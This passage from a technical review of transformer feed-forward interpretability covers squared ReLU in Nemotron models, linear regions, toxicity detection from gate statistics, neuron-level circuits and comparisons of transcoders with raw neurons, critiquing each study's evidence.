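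The main exception is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which uses squared ReLU, or ReLU(z)², rather than plain ReLU. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes models of 8 and 56 billion parameters with this activation, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) keep it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales the design up to 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) to 550 billion. *Training nGPT* (2026) confirms that the Nemotron 3 architecture uses squared ReLU. The much smaller models in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) also use squared ReLU, following nanochat, an open codebase for training small language models.

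Since ReLU(z)² equals ReLU(z) times z, a squared ReLU neuron is a gated ReLU neuron whose two weight rows are identical. Its boundaries are exact and it contributes nothing when it is off, but the function within each region is quadratic.

| Feed-forward block | Within a region | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Affine | Yip and colleagues' addition models |
| Squared ReLU | Quadratic | Nemotron 3 Nano |
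| GELU | Roughly affine, away from the boundaries | GPT-2 |
| SwiGLU | Roughly quadratic, away from the boundaries | Llama 2 |

In Nemotron 3 Super, each feed-forward layer holds 512 small networks called experts, and a router selects 22 of them for each token. That allows about 2 × 10³⁸ selections per layer, and the output can jump where the selection changes. Nemotron models also have few attention layers. In Nemotron Nano 2, only 6 of the 62 layers are attention layers, while 28 are Mamba-2 layers, which also move information between positions. Leaving out attention in such a model therefore leaves most of the mixing between tokens in place.

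Squared ReLU may also perform worse than SwiGLU. *Training nGPT* compared the two in a transformer that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. It found a net advantage of 15–20% for SwiGLU, and the advantage grew with the computing budget.

### Detecting toxic text from seven numbers per layer

The toxicity experiments use only the signs and distances, so they don't depend on the block being piecewise linear. For each token, Balestriero and colleagues computed the share of positive entries in Gx and the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest |gᵢ·x|/‖gᵢ‖ over all neurons. They summarised the share by its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation across the prompt's tokens, and the distance by its minimum, mean and standard deviation. This gives seven numbers per layer, or 224 for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. They trained simple classifiers on these numbers and left the language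 models unchanged.

The harmless texts in the main dataset are passages from the Pile, general-knowledge questions, and inoffensive Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw collection. The toxic texts are Jigsaw's toxic comments and Pile passages where the team inserted a toxic sentence at a random point. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

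A linear classifier reached 99.2% with Llama 2 7B and 98.5% with Mistral 7B, while the best of six existing toxicity detectors reached 82.1%. Another type of classifier, which used only the first three layers of Llama 2 7B, scored 94.7% and took about five milliseconds per text.

This comparison favours the new method because the team trained its classifiers on the same mixture of sources it used for testing. The existing detectors had been trained on other data, in several cases only on Jigsaw comments.

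The features also encode a text's source, which may inflate the score. In a separate test with Llama 2 7B, a linear classifier distinguished harmless Jigsaw comments from text from six other sources with an AUC of 99.3%. If the harmless class contained no Jigsaw comments, a classifier could score well by labeling everything from Jigsaw as toxic. The description of the main dataset includes harmless Jigsaw comments, but an appendix table that explicitly adds them gives an AUC of only 89.8%. The lower figure is the safer estimate, though the classifier may still partly detect that a sentence doesn't fit its surroundings. A test with harmless inserted sentences could rule this out.

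The team also reports 99.88% on the official test of the Jigsaw competition, where the best entry had scored 98.85%. This is hard to reconcile with its other results. On a held-out part of the Jigsaw training data, a linear classifier that used 10% of the labels averaged 86.3%. More labels probably do not explain the difference, since using all the labels in the mixed dataset instead of 5% raised a linear classifier's score by only two points. The competition entry used a more flexible type of classifier, but the team also found plainly wrong labels in the dataset. A near-perfect score on partly wrong labels is a reason to check whether the training and test data overlap.

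The experiments show that a few statistics of the gate signs carry a good deal of information about a prompt. Other short summaries of the same hidden vectors might work as well, so the experiments do not show that linear regions are the reason. The classifiers' success is also not evidence for the proposition about attention, because the classifiers do not use intrinsic dimension.

### Worked examples and correct answers

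Cosentino and Shekkizhar tested intrinsic dimension itself on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. They used GSM8K-Zero, a set of school arithmetic questions that contain their answers, so a model can succeed by extracting the answer instead of calculating it. For each model, they took about 300 prompts that it had answered wrongly and put one to ten question-and-answer pairs before the question. They recorded the change in intrinsic dimension and had another language model grade the new answer.

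In both models, larger increases in the final layer's intrinsic dimension came with a larger share of correct answers. The first layer showed no such relationship. Attention there is spread almost evenly, so any added text raises the intrinsic dimension.

In two controls on the 8B model, Cosentino and Shekkizhar replaced the examples with random tokens or shuffled their text. The final layer's intrinsic dimension rose only a little, and with random tokens it sometimes fell, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. The model still answered about 40% of the questions correctly, which they describe as similar to its results with real examples. They had selected questions that the model got wrong, so some answers were bound to improve after any change to the prompt.

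The controls cannot show that a higher intrinsic dimension causes better answers. Useful examples may help the model find the relevant parts of the question, which may in turn spread the final layer's attention over more tokens. The higher intrinsic dimension would then be a result of the model's success. A causal test would keep the prompt fixed, change only how widely the final layer's attention spreads, for instance by altering the softmax temperature, and measure accuracy. The paper claims in one heading that greater expressive power "does improve" reasoning, but the surrounding text describes a correlation.

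Cosentino and Shekkizhar argue that a network with more linear regions can approximate a function more closely. They illustrate this with small networks fitted to a sine curve. A network with 500 neurons follows the curve more closely than one with 50 because it can divide the curve into shorter straight pieces. In a one-layer transformer, more heads and a longer context also produced more regions and a better fit.

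Adding examples to a prompt is different because it leaves Llama 3's weights, and therefore the regions of its feed-forward blocks, unchanged. Each token still falls into one region per block, but the examples can move tokens into other regions, where the block may do something more useful. Cosentino and Shekkizhar did not count regions in Llama 3. Harder problems also probably don't always use more regions. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) studies piecewise-linear networks along straight lines through their input space and reports that the networks use fewer regions as tasks become more complex.

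### Massive activations and nearby boundaries

More recently, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used the same tools to measure the boundaries near actual inputs in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Massive activations are the few entries of a hidden vector, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They argue that these entries move the vector away from the boundaries, so that small changes to the input switch fewer neurons.

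To count the boundaries near an input, the team places 24 points around it, at a small fixed distance in 12 perpendicular directions and their opposites, and runs them through the network. They then count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others. They call this number "local complexity".

They then set the largest activations to zero and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen ones. The models included Pythia 160M, from a family of open models with published training checkpoints, and a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The stability column gives the share of predictions that did not change under an attack designed to alter them.

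| Model and change | Accuracy | Stability | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, unchanged | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT, largest 4 removed | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT, random 4 removed | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia, unchanged | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia, largest 6 removed | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia, random 6 removed | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

This is better causal evidence than the reasoning experiment because the team changed the activations directly. However, removing them also cut both models' accuracy by at least half, so part of the lost stability may come from general damage. The random control matches the number of removed entries but not their size.

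Fahradyan and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large activation in one entry of a vector puts the vector as far as desired from every boundary, provided the neurons' weights on that entry are large enough. Their proof assumes a ReLU network without attention or normalisation. The guarantee fails with RMSNorm, because every normalised vector has length √d and so cannot be further than √d from a boundary through the origin.

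Normalisation could also explain the measurements. If a massive activation makes a residual vector ten times longer, dividing by the length makes a given change in the other entries about ten times smaller. The 24 points then lie closer together when they reach the feed-forward block, and fewer boundaries separate them, even if the vector is no further from any boundary.

In Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew during training as local complexity fell and the model became more robust to small changes in its token embeddings. Unlike Llama 2, Pythia has massive activations at every token, and Fahradyan and colleagues leave open whether Llama 2 becomes robust in the same way.

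## Reading single feed-forward neurons as pattern detectors

Linear regions describe all the neurons of a block at once, and there are far too many regions to examine one by one. Researchers can also study a block one neuron at a time by looking at the texts that switch each neuron on and checking which words it then makes more likely. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) set out this approach in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

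### Keys and values

Call neuron i's row of W₁ its key kᵢ, its entry of b₁ its bias βᵢ, and its column of W₂ its value vᵢ. The block's output is then

y = b₂ + Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ·x + βᵢ) vᵢ

A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero adds nothing to the block's output. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value raises the scores of tokens likely to come next. The neuron's coefficient, ReLU(kᵢ·x + βᵢ), measures how strongly the pattern is present.

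This is the linear-region formula with its terms grouped by neuron. Each active neuron adds vᵢkᵢᵀ to the region's matrix W₂ diag(s) W₁ and βᵢvᵢ to its constant. In the XOR block at (0.8, 0.6), the coefficients are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the values are 1, 1 and −2, so the output is 0.6, the same as the region's map 2 − x₁ − x₂ gives. An analyst writes down a region's map by listing every neuron at one input, but reads a single neuron by comparing many inputs.

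The terms "key" and "value" come from memory networks, an earlier design that applied softmax to the products of an input with a set of learned keys. The formula also matches an attention head with ReLU in place of softmax, except that the keys and values are weights and so stay the same for every text. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still starts from this formula and treats attention as routing information between tokens.

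### What people found in 160 neurons

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and, for each neuron, collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that produced its highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings.

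In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the texts a neuron responded to often ended in the same word. One neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common from layer 10 upwards, such as television shows for one neuron in layer 16. In a separate test on 1,600 neurons, deleting the last token of a text changed the coefficients less in the upper layers, which is consistent with this difference between layers.

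The evidence about values was weaker. Multiplying each value by the model's output embedding gives a score for every token. The top-scoring token almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example in layers 1 to 10, and it matched for at most 3.5% of neurons in the layers above. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the upper values do contain information about the next word, but for most neurons the top token did not predict it. The prediction worked well for a neuron in layer 15 whose top token, "each", was the next word in 68% of its 50 strongest examples, such as "But when bees and wasps resemble".

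The strongest examples are also a small and unusual sample. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were on, so an average neuron is on at ten million or more of the training set's 100 million positions. A label based on 25 of them may not describe the rest well. The students did not annotate random directions for comparison, which would have shown how easily people find patterns in any list sorted this way.

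Hundreds of neurons are active at once, so a single neuron rarely determines the block's output. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top token differed from the top token of each individual neuron.

### Dead neurons, token detectors and position neurons

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) records only whether each neuron is on or off. It studies OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU, a neuron that is off adds exactly zero, so the study could take every activation into account instead of only the strongest few.

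In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons stayed off throughout 20 million tokens of varied text. These dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Every input falls on the side of a dead neuron's boundary where it outputs zero, so deleting the neuron would change nothing on this text. It might still respond to something too rare to appear there.

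Other neurons in the first half responded to particular tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. This is a much stricter standard than a shared pattern in 25 examples. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its total, and smaller models had fewer. Most of them covered variants of one word. Different layers covered largely different tokens, so the largest model had detectors for more than 10,000 tokens overall but for no more than 1,500 in any one layer. Neurons that responded to two- or three-token sequences also became more common with model size, and the gap between small and large models was wider for these neurons than for token detectors.

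A detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", as the key-value account predicts. It also lowered the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors likewise lowered the scores of the tokens that activate them. This may be because the residual stream begins as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one.

Some neurons depended on position instead of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off in regular bands that together covered every position up to 2,048. Banded neurons were the most common kind of position neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models had no banded neurons, and their position neurons followed broader ranges. Voita and colleagues saw these neurons as evidence against the key-value account as a general theory, since their keys match no textual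 pattern and their values don't seem to favour any meaningful set of words.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model broke the trend, with no dead neurons and no comparable group of neurons tied to a few tokens. Unlike the others, it applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before. A seemingly minor design choice can therefore determine whether single neurons are readable.

### Why the field left neurons, and why some returned

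Most neurons are harder to interpret than token detectors. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in a project he had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons for giving up on neurons: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Many researchers turned to learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders.

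Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reopened the question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pointing out that earlier comparisons had often used the entries of the block's output y instead of the activations before W₂. The activations are a better choice because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes them more likely to take on separate roles during training. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs.

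A circuit here is a small set of neurons that accounts for one behaviour. The team studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The athlete that the managers like" continues with "does" or "do". They measured the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose neurons and 40 pairs to test them.

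They ranked the neurons by multiplying the difference in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by the derivative of the verb score with respect to that activation. When computing the derivative, they froze the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the curved part of SiLU at their values on the given sentence. They then tested the ranking on the original model with nothing frozen, keeping the top-ranked neurons and setting all others to their average activation. The test can therefore expose ranking errors caused by freezing attention.

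They called a circuit faithful if it restores the behaviour:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the verb score difference when every neuron is set to its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and all others intact, and should be near 0. About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, which made neurons comparable to learned features. Neurons are counted separately at each position, and the model has about 459,000 per position.

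The 200 neurons rely on attention to produce the behaviour, because the verb has to agree with "athlete", four words before the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry information that far. The test leaves every attention head running. Suppose the score difference is 4 in the full model, 1 with all neurons at their averages and 3.7 with the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. The baseline of 1 includes whatever attention achieves with averaged neurons, so faithfulness measures the share of the neurons' contribution that the circuit recovers, not the share of the whole behaviour.

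Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", leaving the other 234 unexplained. Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state. These results are direct evidence that the model uses these neurons. Neither Geva and colleagues nor Voita and colleagues had such evidence for the neurons they studied.

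Larger claims followed in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He argues that most apparently unrelated meanings grew out of one another. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply based on 23 open models, used the same limit on the loss. It found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, 21.5% against 37.9%, but about twenty times as many neurons per token. A model can thus use a smaller percentage of its neurons and still leave more of them for someone to read.

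### From "detects" to "uses"

A label such as "detects X" comes from the inputs that activate a neuron, but whether the model uses X depends on what the neuron's output does, so the label may not match the neuron's effect. For example, Arora and colleagues grouped one neuron under "say Austin" even though its automatic description is "words ending in 'un'". Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the prediction both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though its description doesn't mention John. This neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings when judged by its inputs, but its output means the same thing in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time.

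Llama's gated neurons are harder to label than ReLU neurons because their coefficients can be negative. A ReLU neuron can only add its value vector, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, so a gated neuron may need two descriptions.

Switching off a single neuron is not a reliable test of whether the model uses it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter for the same prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the effect of removing neurons with KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The median was 4.99 when they removed all six neurons. It was 0.053 when they kept the six, along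 with four neurons that rank among the most important for more than 20% of all prompts, and removed all the others in those layers.

None of the six neurons in this group is necessary on its own. Removing any one of them left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, even with nearly all the other neurons in the six layers switched off. Yet the strongest neuron, without the other five, reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them.

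Neuron groups this clear explain only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups.

### The part of the pattern that attention supplies

Even a neuron that the model demonstrably uses can respond only to what is already in the vector at its position. For the kinds of neuron in OPT, it is possible to work out what attention must have contributed:

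| Neuron responds to | Must attention supply the information? |
|---|---|
| The current token | No, the token's embedding contains it |
| A sequence of two or three tokens | Yes |
| Position, in a model with position vectors | No, the position vector contains it |
| Position, in a model without position vectors | Yes |

The last row describes a real experiment in which Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without position vectors, and it still developed neurons that depend strongly on position. Without attention, a neuron in such a model would respond identically to a given token wherever it appeared, so attention must have computed the position. A head could do this by spreading its weight evenly over all tokens so far, because the first token's share is then 1/10 at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100. The label "responds to early positions" would correctly describe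 such a neuron, but it would leave out attention's role in computing the position.

Phrases raise the same problem. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Take a simplified ReLU neuron that should be on at "yourself" only when "do it" comes just before:

ReLU(y + q + p − 2.5)

The neuron ReLU(y + q + p − 2.5) detects the phrase "do it yourself". Here y is 1 if the current token is "yourself", q indicates that the previous token is "it", and p indicates that the token before that is "do". The embedding supplies y, but q and p are zero until attention heads write them. Suppose one head gives "it" a weight of 0.9 and another gives "do" a weight of 0.8. Then q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, and the neuron outputs 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 2.5 = 0.2. In "be yourself", q and p are both zero, so the sum is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the neuron outputs zero.

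Now suppose that the second head also attends to something earlier in the text, so its weight on "do" falls to 0.5. The sum becomes −0.1 and the neuron is off, although the three words are the same. The neuron's formula is exact in both cases, but it takes q and p as given. To predict when the neuron will recognise the phrase, an analyst also has to know how the heads set their weights.

Alternatively, an earlier feed-forward neuron might detect "do it" at the position of "it", and a later attention head might copy that result to the position of "yourself". The phrase neuron could then have the same strongest examples, label and effect on the prediction as in the first route, so studying it alone could not distinguish the two. Switching off the earlier neuron at the position of "it" could, because this would disable the phrase neuron only if the model uses the second route.

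This gap does not matter for some purposes, because a detector can be useful even if nobody knows how its input came about. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to find harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Leaving out attention matters more for explaining what a model does with a long text. In one of Shilov and colleagues' prompts, malware disguises itself as "Delta.exe", and the model later has to repeat the name. Removing seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 changed the next word from "Delta" to "location". One of these neurons was critical, and removing it alone raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But feed-forward neurons at the last position have no direct access to the file name earlier in the text. Attention heads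 that copy earlier text, known as induction heads, are the obvious candidates for bringing it there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the neurons may work alongside these heads, but they did not test this. They measured and removed neurons only at the last position, so the experiment identifies neurons that the model needs to repeat the name but does not trace how the name reached them.

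## Replacing the feed-forward block with a sparse ReLU network

A researcher who reads single neurons has to work with the ones that training produced, and many of these respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead train a second network to imitate the block. This network, called a transcoder, has many more neurons than the block but switches on only a few of them for any input. For a normalised input x, it computes

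f(x) = ReLU(E x + b)

T(x) = D f(x) + c

Researchers call a transcoder's hidden neurons features. Feature i has an encoder eᵢ (its row of E) and a decoder dᵢ (its column of D), which correspond to the key and value of an ordinary neuron. If F is the original block, training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖F(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises differences between the outputs of the transcoder and the feed-forward block. The second penalises activations, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the terms. A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture but is trained to reproduce its own input, so it represents a single vector rather than the block's computation from input to output.

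A transcoder is a ReLU block, so the formula for linear regions applies to it. Its map on any input is D diag(s) E plus a constant, and the matrix product is a sum with one term for each active feature. One open transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 features per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons in the original block, but only about 47 features are active for a typical token. In the blocks that Geva and colleagues studied, hundreds of neurons were active at once.

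The transcoder is also exactly piecewise linear even when the original block is not, as with Gemma's gated blocks. Many recent transcoders replace ReLU with TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations, or JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. With either function, the transcoder still computes one affine map per region, but its output can jump at the boundaries.

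### Fixed weights between features

The main attraction of transcoders is that they make it easy to calculate how one feature affects a later one. When feature i is on, it adds fᵢ(x)dᵢ to the residual stream. A feature in a later layer, with encoder e, takes the dot product of e with the stream. Because the stream is a sum, feature i's direct contribution to that product is

fᵢ(x) (dᵢ·e)

The activation fᵢ(x) depends on the input, while dᵢ·e is a product of weights that stays the same for every text.

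Suppose a later feature has the encoder (0.5, 1, 1) and a bias of −0.5. An earlier feature A has the decoder (2, 0, 1), so its fixed product with that encoder is 2. Another earlier feature, B, has the decoder (0, −1, 0) and a product of −1. If A's activation is 0.3 and B's is 1, the later feature gets 0.6 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.9 and stays off. If A's activation rises to 1.5, it gets 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and switches on. Normalisation scales all contributions by the same factor, which varies by prompt but does not change their ratios.

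The original block has no such constant between a meaningful direction in its input and one in its output, because the effect of one on the other depends on which neurons are on. In the XOR block, a small step along (1, 1) raises the output at a rate of 2 at the point (0.3, 0.4) and lowers it at the same rate at (0.8, 0.6). Ge, Zhu and colleagues, who developed transcoders in parallel, call the constant connection between features "edge invariance" in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They point out that a transcoder also contains a nonlinearity, but that it acts on neurons that sparsity makes interpretable.

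When an attention head carries the effect to another position, the contribution becomes

a fᵢ(x) (e·V dᵢ)

where a is the attention weight and V is the head's OV matrix. The product e·V dᵢ is still fixed, but a depends on the whole prompt. If the product is 3 and the activation is 2, the contribution is 3 at an attention weight of 0.5 and only 0.6 at a weight of 0.1.

Ge and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. A feature that responds to an opening square bracket activates a later feature for text inside square brackets, and about 84% of the effect passes through one attention head. The head attends less to the bracket as the text continues, so the effect weakens even though the fixed product does not change. Dunefsky and colleagues treat attention scores as given when they trace features and list this as a limitation.

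### How transcoders performed

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and compared them with sparse autoencoders on sparsity, on how well the model still predicted text with the learned network in place, and on how interpretable people found the features. Transcoders did at least as well on all three. In blind case studies on GPT-2 Small, they also tried to work out what a feature responds to by tracing its connections, without reading the texts that activate it. They correctly identified one feature as a detector of semicolons in citations, which is good evidence that the fixed products contain usable information.

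Later comparisons also favoured transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to describe how fine-tuning for reasoning changed a 7-billion-parameter model, and reports that the transcoder features score higher than feed-forward neurons on automated interpretability tests.

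These comparisons test whether the features are readable and whether the transcoder's outputs are close to the block's, but not whether the transcoder computes its outputs in the same way.

### The same output from a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which a transcoder does not learn the same mechanism as the original block. The block returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Transcoders trained on this block normally learned the same neurons. But when the vector p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for p.

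For example, such a feature might add p ReLU(p·x − 2) to the output. At x = p the dot product is 3, so the feature adds p, which is the correct output. The faithful solution needs three active features at this point, so the sparsity penalty favours the special feature, even though the original block has no special mechanism for p.

If the first entry of p rises to 1.1, the block returns 1.1, 1, 1 in the first three entries, while the special feature returns 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. For those entries, the block's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix and the special feature's is a matrix of ones. Jacobian alignment, a common measure of agreement, treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here it is 3/(√3 × 3), or 0.58, even though the outputs at p are identical.

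For a ReLU block, the Jacobian with respect to the normalised input is the matrix the block applies in the current linear region, so comparing Jacobians tests whether a replacement has the same local linear maps as the block. Reconstruction instead measures the distance between the two outputs, and output match measures how much the whole model's predictions change when the replacement is used.

Adding a penalty for differences between the Jacobians removed the special feature in Olah's example. He describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match between the Jacobians is desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the block's Jacobian will contain traces of them, which a good explanation should leave out.

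Transcoders that replace several layers can diverge further from the model's own computation. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that these transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The transcoder still matches the model's behaviour, but the resulting explanation omits the intermediate steps.

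### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Arora and colleagues found that circuits of raw neurons can be as compact as circuits of learned features, which raised the question of what transcoders add. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons.

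All these models have gated blocks, so the comparison first requires an encoder for a gated neuron. Let g and u be the neuron's rows of the two input matrices. Its activation is SiLU(g·x)(u·x), or the same with GELU in place of SiLU. When g·x is large, this is close to (g·x)(u·x), whose derivative with respect to x is

(u·x) g + (g·x) u

The derivative points along u + g when u·x and g·x are about equal, and along u − g when u·x is negative and about the same magnitude as g·x. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones.

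They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. This standard is demanding, since two random vectors of length 2,560, the length used in Gemma 3 4B, rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

In a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of one transcoder's features but 63.8% of its activations, because they activated more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of activations was 82.8% in Gemma 3 27B and lowest, at 38.0%, in a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B.

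The figures above use a threshold of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, neuron features account for more than half of activations in seven of the 13 transcoders, but only 14% in one for Qwen 3 1.7B. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers. In the same Gemma 3 4B transcoder, their share was 22% in early layers and 53% in the second half.

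Neuron features also behave like their neurons. A classifier using only a neuron's activation can usually predict whether the matching feature is on, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. But the features are more selective. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they typically switch on about a third as often as their neurons.

### Which features recur

If a feature reflects something in the block, it should appear again in a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

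| Features per transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recurred at every width. Of the remaining features, about 9% recurred in the narrowest transcoders and about 1% in the widest. Adding nearly a million features produced only about 12,000 more recurring ones.

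The result depends on the training method. With JumpReLU, 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, but there were only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the recurring features were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. Their conclusion that most reliably learned features are neuron features fits most of their TopK runs but not this JumpReLU run.

Many of the other features in the TopK transcoders had not moved far from their random starting weights. Their encoders still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with the starting values, while those of neuron features had a median close to zero. Starting the encoders from the directions of neurons instead raised the share with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore imitate a block equally well with very different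 encoders, so a low loss does not show that a transcoder has found the block's own parts.

### Which features match the Jacobian

The Jacobian results are consistent with this. The full Gemma 3 4B transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the block. Its neuron features alone reached the same value, while its other features alone reached about 0.05. Keeping an equal number of the block's own strongest neurons and deleting the rest did as well or better in late layers, without any training.

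A gated block's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Each neuron's term is its column of W₂ times a combination of its two input rows. A feature with nearly the same encoder and decoder as a neuron contributes nearly the same term, so these neuron features were bound to match well. The small contribution of the other features is more informative, because a feature that combined several neurons in the way the block does could have matched several terms at once.

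The overall value is low partly because a sum of about 47 terms cannot reproduce a Jacobian to which thousands of neurons contribute. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best possible alignment for that number of terms and found that pruned neurons achieve most of it. Jacobians describe only the effect of small changes to the input, and the team did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to large ones.

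Removing features from a model gives less clear results. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching these off cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%.

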